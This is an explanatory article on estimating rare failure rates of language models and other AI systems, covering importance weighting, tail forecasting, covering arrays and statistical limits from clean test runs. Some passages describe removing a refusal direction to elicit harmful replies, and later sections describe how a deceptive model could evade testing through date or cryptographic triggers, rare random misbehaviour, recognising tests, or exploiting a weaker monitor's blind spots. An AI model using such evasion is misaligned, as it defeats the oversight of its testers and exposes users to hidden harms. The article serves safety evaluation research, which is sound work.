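### When a few weights dominate

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeated runs. A single run can still be far off. Suppose the bot fails in two ways:

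- The first kind of failure occurs in 20% of test emails but only one in a million real ones, so its weight is 0.000005.
- The second occurs in one test email in 10,000 but one real email in 100,000, so its weight is 0.1.

The true rate is 11 per million. A run of 1,000 test emails has a 90% chance of missing the second kind of failure entirely. In that case, the tester sees about 200 failures and estimates a rate of one per million, which is one eleventh of the true rate. If the second kind appears once, the estimate rises to 101 per million, about nine times the true rate.

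After a search, the test distribution can easily give too little probability to failures that matter in the real distribution, because a search concentrates on the failures it found first. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

A common check is the effective sample size, (Σv)²/Σv², calculated here over the failures. It equals the number of failures when all weights are equal. In the run with one failure of the second kind, it is about 1.02, so the 201 failures give about as much information as one. But in the run that missed the second kind, all the weights are equal, so it is a reassuring 200. The check can detect uneven weights among the failures in the sample, but not failures missing from the sample.

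Long texts make the weights more uneven. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, so small differences multiply. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under one distribution than under another, the whole text is about 17,000 times more likely.

### Rare replies to a single request

The same formula applies to the randomness in a model's replies. The input now stays fixed, R is the model's own distribution over replies, and D is the distribution of a modified model that misbehaves more often. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build the modified model as follows:

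1. Run the original model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and record its activations (the numbers it computes internally). The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing.
2. Partly remove that direction from the activations while the model writes, so that it refuses less often.
3. Keep the result close to the original, either by mixing the two models' probabilities for each token or by handing over to the original after the first few tokens. A version of the cross-entropy method chooses how much to change.
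4. Sample replies from the modified model, have a judge model mark the harmful ones, and weight each by R/D.

Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get round its safeguards. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. A test with one reply per request would have missed nearly all of these requests.

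Importance weighting made it possible to estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method reportedly matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because the reference figures came from 10,000 plain samples per request. At a rate of one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples contain no harmful reply.

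Two later methods estimate the probability of rarer replies. In one, Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model to produce the failure more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original at each token. They strengthen or relax the penalty according to the effective sample size. The training needs no examples of the failure, only a score that rises as a reply gets closer to it. On GPT-2 Small, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples after training were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average. For one group of events, such as the appearance of particular tokens, the method needed over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, including training. These were events whose true probability they could establish independently, and the larger of their two models had only 2.6 billion parameters.

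Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use no second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They start many replies at once, pause at intervals, and use the model's activations to group the partial replies by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then copy some replies and drop others so that each group has about the same number, and divide each group's total weight among its members.

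Suppose 1,000 partial replies each have a weight of 1/1,000, and ten look dangerous. The method replaces those ten with 500 copies that share a total weight of 0.01, so each has a weight of 0.00002. If five of the 500 end in failure, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000. Continuing only the original ten would probably have produced no failures. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the replies, although poor grouping makes it noisier. The tester can also reuse the same samples after changing the definition of failure.

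All three methods need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a chatbot through an online service usually can't use them.

### Harmless changes of wording

Even an accurate failure rate for one request may be a poor guide to the rates for similar requests. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. They estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each version. The table shows examples for two requests, one about spreading xenophobic attitudes and one about making someone feel inferior because of their gender.

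| Request and model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 8 million | 28% |
| Xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |
| Gender, Phi-4 | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 670 |

Plain sampling could not check a figure of one in 200 billion, and selection error inflates the worst of 25 estimates. But Angell and colleagues also sampled 100 new replies to the original and worst wordings of 100 requests. For Llama, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst, so selection error can't explain most of the effect.

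A few wordings can therefore account for nearly all of a category's failures. Suppose people ask a question in 26 equally common ways, and the model gives a harmful reply to one of them 28% of the time and to each of the others once in ten million. The category's failure rate is 1.1%. A tester who picks one wording at random and samples 10,000 replies to it has a 96% chance of picking one of the 25 safer wordings, and would then almost certainly see no failures. Sampling one reply to each of 10,000 generated queries would produce about 108 failures.

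The average also depends on how often real users choose the bad wording. If only one user in a thousand does, the category's rate falls from 1.1% to 0.03%, although its description hasn't changed. A generator that writes about the right topics in the wrong style can give a badly wrong rate. Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* that more natural prompts changed risk estimates by up to an order of magnitude, lowering them for most models and raising them for two.

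### Forecasting the worst query

Real use also involves far more queries than any test, so it will include some that are worse than any the tester saw. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst ones will be. They start from each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a sampled reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability varies even among queries that have never produced a failure.

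The method turns each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel, for which

ln S(ψ) ≈ a·ψ + b

at high scores, with a negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S(ψ) to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability.

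As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose 1 in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000.

| Worst query in | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

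In this example, −ln p on the fitted line shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. After 1,000 queries the tester has probably seen no failures, but the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

Many slightly risky queries can matter as much as one very risky query. If each query produces one reply, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where p_i is the probability that query i produces a failure. For 10,000 queries that each have a one in 10,000 probability of failure, this chance is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined chance, using measured probabilities for ordinary queries and the fitted line for the extreme ones.

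They tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. To save computation, they measured the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes a single pass through the model. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% were that close. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

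A fixed sentence understates the risk because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Angell and colleagues replace it with their importance-weighted estimates, which cover any reply that the judge considers harmful. They then calculate the chance that at least one of n new queries has an elicitation probability above τ:

1 − F(τ)^n,

where F(τ) is the share of test queries at or below τ. If 1% of test queries are above τ, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including one. The predictions matched the results when Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and applied it to the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the new queries were variants of requests already in the test set. Without a fitted tail, this formula also can't forecast a query worse than the worst one tested.

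Both forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They suggest using past traffic or a small trial release as the test set. OpenAI's method of continuing real conversations with a new model would supply suitable queries, at least while people keep using the system in the same way.

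A tester therefore can't mix queries from a search into the test set, because the fitted line would then describe the search rather than real use. A tester can forecast within one category if the generated queries resemble the real ones, but n must then be the number of real queries in that category. If the category makes up one in 1,000 of the bot's ten million monthly emails, n is 10,000 a month.

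Jones and colleagues see search and forecasting as having opposite weaknesses. A search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss common ones by searching the wrong inputs. A forecast starts from typical queries but depends on the tail continuing in a straight line. They checked this assumption over at most three orders of magnitude, and a service with billions of queries would need a longer extrapolation.

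### Estimating without a failing input

Importance weighting requires at least one known failure, and finding one is sometimes infeasible. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string, but the outputs look random, so the probability of any given string is easy to estimate as about one in 2^256.

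Wu and Hilton compared both approaches on language models. They used eight input distributions that they could specify exactly, such as random English words, random Python code ending in a colon, and a character screaming in capital letters. They counted an output as a "failure" if the model's most likely next token was a particular rare one. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for plain sampling to find such rare events.

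Two of the methods use importance weighting over inputs. One estimates how much each token at each position pushes the model towards the target, and makes the tokens with the largest effect more common. The other starts from a random input and changes one token at a time, favouring changes that raise the target's score. It can find pairs of tokens that matter only in combination, and it did better on the larger models.

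Their main alternative, activation extrapolation, uses the model's activations just before it chooses a token. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,000 runs, this gives over four billion combinations. Suppose the target token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large once in 10,000 runs. The tester will see six or seven runs with a large first part and as many with a large second part, but almost certainly none with both. Among the combinations, about one in 100 million will have both, which is the correct probability if the two parts are independent.

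Both importance-weighting methods beat activation extrapolation, which beat plain sampling. The ranking depends partly on the scoring. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would have an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester would not know in practice.

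Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison in 2026 without that adjustment. Importance weighting often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens, because it found no input that produced them, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate the probability. Their own method works in stages. It generates artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If 10% survive each of eight stages, the estimated probability is 0.1^8, or one in 100 million.

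When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all the others on two of the three models and tied with activation extrapolation on the third. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation did best because it tended to overestimate. The new method's estimates were less biased but varied more from one token to another. It also samples from an approximation of the model's real activations, and that approximation may be wrong in the rare region of interest.

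### Searching over Gaussian distributions

The Alignment Research Center describes a way to search over input distributions without running the system on any particular input. It treats the system and the failure check as one large network that outputs 1 for a failure, and works through it as follows:

1. Choose a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) over the inputs, with mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0. The covariance describes how widely the inputs vary and which parts vary together.
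2. Calculate the mean and covariance of the first layer's output. Replace the real distribution of that output, which is usually no longer Gaussian, with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance.
3. Repeat this for every layer, then read off the estimated probability of a failure at the end.
4. Adjust μ_0 and Σ_0 to make that estimate as large as possible.
5. Train the system to lower the estimated probability under the distribution found in step 4.

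The setting θ is the pair (μ_0, Σ_0), and the family is the set of all such Gaussians. The method calculates p(θ) instead of measuring it by testing, so it avoids giving every setting a score of zero. Suppose the check flags a failure when some final number, which has a standard deviation of 1, exceeds 6. If the mean is 0, the estimated failure rate is about one in a billion. If a different input distribution raises the mean to 1, the estimate is about one in 3.5 million. A thousand tests would almost certainly show no failures with either distribution, but the calculated rate is higher for the second.

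The estimate is only as good as the approximation at each layer. A Gaussian can match a distribution's mean and covariance exactly and still give probabilities for extreme values, where rare failures occur, that are off by many orders of magnitude. Step 4 also doesn't keep the chosen distribution close to real use, so a high p(θ) would need the same conversion as any other search result. When the Center described the method, its experiments with this general approach had not yet outperformed importance weighting.

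In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a follow-up from the Center, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) improve on the Gaussian approximation by also tracking cumulants, which describe how each layer's distribution departs from a Gaussian. They tested the method on simple networks with 256 units per layer, random weights and Gaussian inputs. With about as much computation as 5,695 plain samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. It still beat the alternatives for probabilities down to almost one in 57 million.

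These networks were untrained. Training gives the weights a structure that the method's assumptions don't cover, and Wu and colleagues describe trained networks as a key unsolved challenge. Depth also causes problems, as the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling when the networks had eight hidden layers instead of four. For trained language models, the methods that work still rely on sampling text or activations, and the tests with known answers involve small models or simple events.

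The Alignment Research Center hopes to handle trained networks by recording the structure that forms during training and using it to correct the estimates. According to its 2026 account, it does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this. The Center has also spent very little time on real input data. It plans to learn the input distribution from samples of real use and to analyse internals only for the model. Its reason is that training may have shaped the model to look safe to its testers, which is not a concern with customers' questions.

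## What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose the tester runs the support bot on 10,000 generated emails and the failure check flags none of them. The limits this result puts on the bot's failure rate depend on how the tester chose the emails.

### A limit on the average failure rate

If the tester draws a new setting for every email, each email is an independent draw from the mixture, whose failure rate is p̄. The chance of n clean tests is (1 − p̄)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p̄ gives

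p̄ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 10,000 clean tests the limit is 0.0003, or three failures in 10,000 emails. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true average were higher than that, fewer than one run in 20 would come out clean. It does not mean a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, which would also depend on how likely a low rate was before the tests.

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that such a trial doesn't show that the treatment never causes the side effect. A search that finds no failures also leaves the lower limit on the failure rate at zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, often gives a lower limit of zero for rare failures because getting a higher one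 would take a huge number of samples.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to published safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that passes all of them could still fail on up to 0.57% of such prompts, or one in 174. A limit of 1% requires 299 independent prompts, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

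The limit of 3/n requires independent tests. If the tester draws K settings and runs several emails at each, 3/K is a safe limit however the failures are distributed. With 100 settings and 100 emails at each, the limit is 3%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent tests would give. The tester can claim a smaller limit than 3/K only with evidence that emails from the same setting do not tend to pass or fail together.

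A low average failure rate can also hide a high rate in one setting. With 360 equally likely settings, an average of 0.0003 would allow one setting to fail 360 × 0.0003, or about 11%, of the time if the others never failed. The clean run is therefore strong evidence against the bot failing on 20% of long, angry Polish emails about being logged out, but not against it failing on 5% of them.

### A limit on how many settings are worse

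A tester may care more about the worst settings than about the average. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, worked out how many random samples such questions need in the design of control systems. Suppose the tester draws N settings independently, measures the failure rate of each and notes the highest. The chance that all N draws miss the worst 1% of the setting distribution is 0.99^N. This falls below 5% at N = 299, since

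ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

With 299 settings, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the setting distribution is worse than the worst setting seen. If 5% may be worse, 59 settings are enough. Neither number depends on how many parameters the generator has or how the failure rate varies between settings. Nuclear engineers use the same reasoning under the name Wilks' formula. According to *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, it is popular because it is simple and fits existing regulation.

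The guarantee doesn't limit how bad the remaining 1% can be. Three of the bot's 360 settings could fail every time. A sample of 299 draws has a 44% chance of missing any particular setting, including the one that fails on 20% of emails. With so few settings, the tester should try them all, but that isn't possible for a family with millions of settings.

The tester must also know each setting's failure rate exactly. One run may be enough for a simulation with no randomness, but the tester has to estimate a chatbot's failure rate from a sample of replies. Suppose the tester runs 33 emails at each of 299 settings, nearly 10,000 in all, and sees no failures. A setting that fails 1% of the time would produce no failures in 33 emails 72% of the time, so the highest true rate among the 299 may not be zero.

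The tester can still make a weaker claim. If a share ε of the setting distribution has a failure rate of at least t, each draw reveals a failure with probability at least ε·(1 − (1 − t)^m), where m is the number of emails per setting. A clean run with K settings then gives, with 95% confidence,

ε ≤ (3/K) / (1 − (1 − t)^m).

In this example, at most 1.03% of the distribution fails 10% of the time or more, and at most 3.5% fails 1% of the time or more.

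### The chance of including a combination

For generators with on-off features, the tester can calculate how likely the tests are to include a particular combination. If a fair coin decides each feature, a setting has the required values of k features with probability 2^−k. The chance that at least one of n settings has them is

1 − (1 − 2^−k)^n.

Suppose a failure occurs only when certain features are on (triggers) and others are off (suppressors), and each setting turns every feature on or off independently with equal probability. If the failure depends on five features in total, 100 settings have a 95.8% chance of including the required combination at least once. If it depends on ten, 1,000 settings have a 62.4% chance.

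These figures are for one combination chosen in advance. The chance of including every combination is much lower. The 19 language features in the compiler experiment from *Swarm Testing* form 11,628 groups of five. With 100 coin-toss settings, about 490 of those groups would never be switched on together. With 1,000 settings, every group of five would almost certainly be switched on together at least once, but about 35,000 of the 92,378 groups of ten would still be missed.

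A covering array removes the element of chance for small combinations. It is a list of settings that includes every combination of values for any t parameters. Souto, d’Amorim and Gheyi, in *Balancing Soundness and Efficiency for Practical Testing of Configurable Systems*, give an example with three options in a text editor:

| Setting | Toolbar | Word count | Menu bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | on |
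| 2 | off | on | off |
| 3 | on | off | off |
| 4 | on | on | on |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off, so four settings cover every pair. But the table leaves out four of the eight possible settings. A bug that appears only when all three options are off would go unnoticed.

The reduction in tests compared with random testing grows with the number of parameters. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of settings for any three of ten on-off features. Setting each feature by coin toss in 13 tests would miss about 170 of these 960 combinations. For ten parameters with four values each, an array needs 151 tests to cover every three-way combination, while random testing needs over 900.

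The guide also considers nine settings of an Android phone, which have 172,800 possible combinations. Testing an app on every combination, at 15 minutes each, would take about 24 years of staff time.

| Combinations covered | Tests | Share of all 172,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Every two settings | 29 | 0.02% |
| Every three | 137 | 0.08% |
| Every four | 625 | 0.4% |
| Every five | 2,532 | 1.5% |
| Every six | 9,168 | 5.3% |

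The number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t parameters grows roughly as v^t·log n, where n is the number of parameters and v is the number of values each can take. Adding parameters therefore requires few extra tests, and NIST has built arrays for more than 2,000 parameters. Adding values or covering larger combinations requires many more tests.

### How many parameters a failure needs

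Covering arrays work well only if failures depend on few parameters. There is good evidence that this holds for ordinary software. In one NASA database system, 67% of failures depended on a single parameter value, 93% on at most two, and 98% on at most three. NIST has not seen a failure that needed more than six. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) repeats this finding, citing earlier studies.

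*TestifAI* (2026) describes work that applies covering arrays to neural networks and notes that the method still assumes failures depend on only a few parameters. The bot breaks that assumption because its failure needs four features at once. Forty settings are enough to cover every pair of the bot's parameter values, and 120 are enough to cover every combination of three. If the tester labels the options in a random order before building the array, the bad setting has an 11% chance of being among the 40 and a 33% chance of being among the 120.

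In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured what such shortcuts miss. They altered both the image and the wording of 1,500 questions about photographs, using five kinds of image change, such as blurring, and five kinds of text change, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave each question 20 altered images and 20 altered wordings, or 400 pairs. They ran all 400 pairs for each question on four models, so they could check any smaller set of tests against the full results.

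Two Qwen models correctly answered many questions both in the original form and with each of the 40 single changes. They failed on 26% to 29% of these questions with at least one of the 400 pairs of changes. In one case, slight blurring and a few misread letters each left the answer correct, but together they changed it from "black" to "brown". The models failed fewer than 0.6% of the paired tests overall, so they failed on about nine of the 400 pairs for each affected question, on average. A model can therefore have a low average failure rate and still fail at least once on a large share of questions.

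Testing the 25 pairs in which both changes were at full strength found 65% to 68% of the affected questions. Among the questions that passed all 25 tests, 11% to 14% failed on other tests. Covering arrays, also with 25 tests, found only 53% to 57% of the affected questions. Ordering the tests based on which pairs had caused failures in other models found about 80%.

The guarantee from full pairwise coverage also depends on how the tester defines the parameters. Wan and Wang treated the kind and strength of each change as four separate parameters, so 25 tests covered every pair of values. If they had treated the altered image as one parameter with 20 values and the altered wording as another, full pairwise coverage would have taken all 400 tests.

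A language model can also pass a test by luck. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single replies from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority result from 20 replies to the same prompt, and the two differed about 7.5% of the time. An array that includes the dangerous combination only once may therefore miss the failure.

### From the tests to real use

None of these limits applies to real use without an assumption about real inputs. With R(x) and D(x) as in importance weighting, suppose that R(x) ≤ B·D(x) for every input, so that no input is more than B times as likely in real use as in the tests. Then

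p_real = Σ R(x)·C(M(x)) ≤ B·Σ D(x)·C(M(x)) = B·p_test.

The real failure rate is at most B times the test rate, so n clean tests limit it to about 3B/n.

Suppose one member of the family has a weight of 1/1,000 in the setting distribution and all real inputs come from that member. B is then at most 1,000, and 10,000 tests without a failure give a limit of 1,000 × 0.0003 = 0.3, so they don't rule out a 30% failure rate on real inputs. Only about ten of the 10,000 test inputs came from that member, and the rule of 3/n gives the same limit for ten tests.

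Suppose that short, calm English emails about passwords make up 5% of the bot's real emails but only one in 360 test emails, and that no other kind is more under-represented. Then B is 18 and the limit is 0.54%, assuming that generated emails of each kind have the same distribution as real ones. The limit is far above the bot's actual failure rate of one in a million because it allows for all the failures being in the most under-tested kind of email.

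B is infinite if the generator can't produce some real input. If such inputs make up a share δ of real use, and B holds for the rest, the limit becomes B·p_test + δ. For example, if 1% of customers write in a language the generator never uses, no number of clean tests can bring the limit below 1%.

Kaur makes the same point about safety benchmarks and compares two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur notes that the benchmarks may be much closer to what attackers send.

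### What steering does to the limits

The limits on the average rate and on the share of worse settings require draws from one fixed setting distribution, but a steered search keeps changing it. Suppose the tester runs 50 rounds of 200 emails, updates the distribution after each round, and sees no failures. Only the first 200 emails came from the original distribution, so the limit on its average failure rate is 3/200, or 1.5%, rather than 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The other 9,800 emails limit the average rate only over the later distributions. If misleading scores steered the search towards English emails about refunds, most of the 9,800 are weak evidence about Polish emails.

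The guarantee from 299 settings fails for the same reason. A steered search may try 299 settings that are all about refunds, and the worst of them could be better than most settings on other topics.

A separate fixed sample solves both problems. Before the search starts, the tester sets aside 3,000 of the 10,000 tests and draws a new setting for each from the original distribution. If all 3,000 pass, the average failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, regardless of the results of the other 7,000. For the worst-setting guarantee, the tester measures 299 randomly drawn settings before steering the search. Steering can then only raise the worst rate seen, so the guarantee still holds.

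The developers need a new fixed sample each time they change the bot. Even then, repeated attempts weaken the result. A bot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the developers make 14 repairs that leave that rate unchanged and test each version on a new sample, there is a 51% chance that at least one passes.

Steering also invalidates the formula for coin-toss settings, but here the tester can count which combinations the search tried. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes measures of this kind for any set of tests, however the tester chose them.

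A steered search that finds nothing can be strong evidence if the tester knows how often it finds a failure that exists. Kaur suggests measuring this on a model known to have the failure. Suppose the search reports a failure in 90% of runs on such models and in 10% of runs on acceptable ones. A run that reports no failure is then nine times as likely for an acceptable model as for a bad one. A tester with a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 of them to get equally strong evidence that a failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

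If a search reports a failure in 90% of runs on bad models and 85% of runs on acceptable ones, a clean run is only 1.5 times as likely for an acceptable model as for a bad one. A high success rate on bad models is therefore not enough to make a clean run strong evidence that a model is acceptable. Each complete search counts as one trial when estimating these rates, however many prompts it uses. A clean run is evidence only about failures like the ones in the known bad models. A search that reliably finds invented refund policies may be useless for finding a failure that depends on the date.

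### Triggers that sampling cannot reach

A system can satisfy all these limits and still contain a dangerous failure. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, an AI system behaves catastrophically whenever its input solves a particular logic puzzle. The puzzle has many true-or-false variables and conditions, and each condition rules out one of the eight possible combinations of values for three of the variables. A random input therefore meets each condition with probability 7/8. For a randomly chosen puzzle with 100 variables and 400 conditions, a random input meets all the conditions with an average probability of (7/8)^400, or about one in 10^23.

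A generator that sets the variables by coin toss can produce every solution, and there may be millions of them. But 10,000 tests would almost certainly all pass, and so would a trillion. Steering the search wouldn't help either if there are no near misses to guide it. A computer could probably solve a puzzle this small if the tester knew what it was, but researchers widely believe that no method can solve all large puzzles of this type quickly.

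The Center notes that a system could avoid detection without a special trigger by misbehaving at random, rarely enough to get through training. If the bot did this once in ten million replies, 10,000 tests would have a 0.1% chance of revealing it. At ten million emails a month, there would be a 63% chance of at least one case in the first month.

### Inputs that the system expects but testers cannot make

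Hilton's talk on the Center's work, *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on old newspaper articles, but a capable model may detect that other details don't fit. Real articles from 2032 will be convincing, but nobody can write them yet.

Hilton suggests randomising the details. Testers don't know who will be president in 2032, so they draw the name at random and do the same for other facts, in the hope that some combination will pass the model's checks. This produces a family of input distributions, almost all of which yield articles that fail those checks. Suppose the model checks five details, and a random choice for each looks right one time in 100. All five look right in one article in ten billion, so 10,000 tests have a one in a million chance of including an article that passes. Hilton therefore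 wants to pair such distributions with methods that estimate the probability from the model's internals.

Even this may fail if a model relies on cryptography. A model could wait for an input that a function such as SHA-256 turns into a string beginning with many zeros. Testers could describe such inputs exactly and still be unable to produce one. The Center adds that a model might choose a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve in the future.

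### Missed failures and recognised tests

If the failure check catches only a share r of failures, the upper limit on the true average failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(r·n). The tests place no limit on the rate of any kind of failure the check never catches.

The Alignment Research Center is particularly concerned about a strong system whose actions a weaker AI system has to judge. If the weaker system has some small chance of recognising each catastrophic action, a good enough estimate could still tell a deceptive system from a harmless one. But if the weaker system is certain to miss some of these actions and the strong system knows which ones, the strong system can take them and appear harmless.

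Evaluation awareness has a similar effect. If the bot recognises 90% of the test emails and behaves well on them, only the other 1,000 emails show how it treats customers. The limit is then 0.3%, and the tester may not know what share the bot recognised. Kaur adds that once a model adopts one policy for every test it recognises, those tests no longer provide independent evidence.

### Failures inside the trained ranges

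In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested whether image classifiers are reliable within the ranges used to train them. They used computer-generated images, so they knew the exact training distribution. They trained the classifiers on about 500,000 pictures of objects from 11 categories. Each picture had one to four lights, with 11 numbers describing each light and another ten describing the camera. For example, the camera's distance from the object ranged from 0.5 to 8 units, and its field of view from 35 to 100 degrees.

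They then took new images that a classifier had labelled correctly and searched nearby camera or light settings within the training ranges for an error.

| Classifier | Correct on random images | Error found by changing the camera | Error found by changing the lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
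| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58% | 85% | 65% |

The changes were small. For ResNet18, the camera position moved by an average of 1.83% of its range. A later version of the study, *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search*, reports similar findings for two collections of natural images.

These classifiers also made many errors on random images, so errors close to correctly classified images are not very surprising. Madan and colleagues got a more surprising result in a simpler experiment, where they trained networks to separate two groups of points, one with every coordinate between −10 and 10 and the other with every coordinate between 20 and 40. The networks were over 99% accurate on new random points. But unless the training set was very large, the search found an error within the trained ranges near almost every correctly classified point.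 A low average failure rate therefore does not rule out frequent failures when a person or a process selects the inputs.

With 20 coordinates, the networks became robust once they had enough training data. With 100 coordinates, robustness took almost 100 times as much data, and with 500, even ten million points were not enough. When 20,000 of the errors were added to a training set of 100,000 points with 100 coordinates, the search still found an error every time.

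In the image experiment, the errors were spread across camera positions with no clear pattern, so a search over settings would have had little to isolate. The same was true of the reworded questions that Hu and colleagues studied.

### Whether partial coverage is still worthwhile

Testing for ordinary mistakes can be useful even if it doesn't find them all. In the earlier example with 35 failures a month, the two kinds of email that a search could isolate caused 30 of them. If the developers fix both without creating new problems, the bot will mislead five customers a month instead of 35, even though the tester knows nothing more about the other five.

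The benefit depends on whether the repair also works for similar inputs. Correcting a faulty line of code usually fixes the failure for every input that reaches that line. Retraining a neural network on its errors may fix only those examples, as Madan and colleagues found with their points.

Testers can also use partial coverage to compare systems, but this often takes more tests than setting an upper limit on one system's failure rate. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%. That is about 12 times the 299 prompts needed to set a limit of 1% for one model. If both models pass every test, the tester has the same limit for both and no reason to rank one above the other.

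A run with no failures is better at distinguishing between high failure rates than between very low ones. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the odds that a system's failure rate is one in 10,000 rather than one in 1,000 are about 8,000 times higher than before, but the odds that it is one in ten million rather than one in a million have risen by less than 1%.

The reply is weakest for a system that chooses when to misbehave. Ordinary mistakes happen whether or not anyone is testing, so fixing the ones that tests find probably removes a fair share of those that customers would meet. A deceptive system would misbehave where it expects no test, and fixing the failures that testers find might not prevent that. The harm a single failure can do also matters. Cutting invented refund policies by 85% is a clear improvement, but the same cut may not make a system safe enough to release if one remaining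 failure could be catastrophic.
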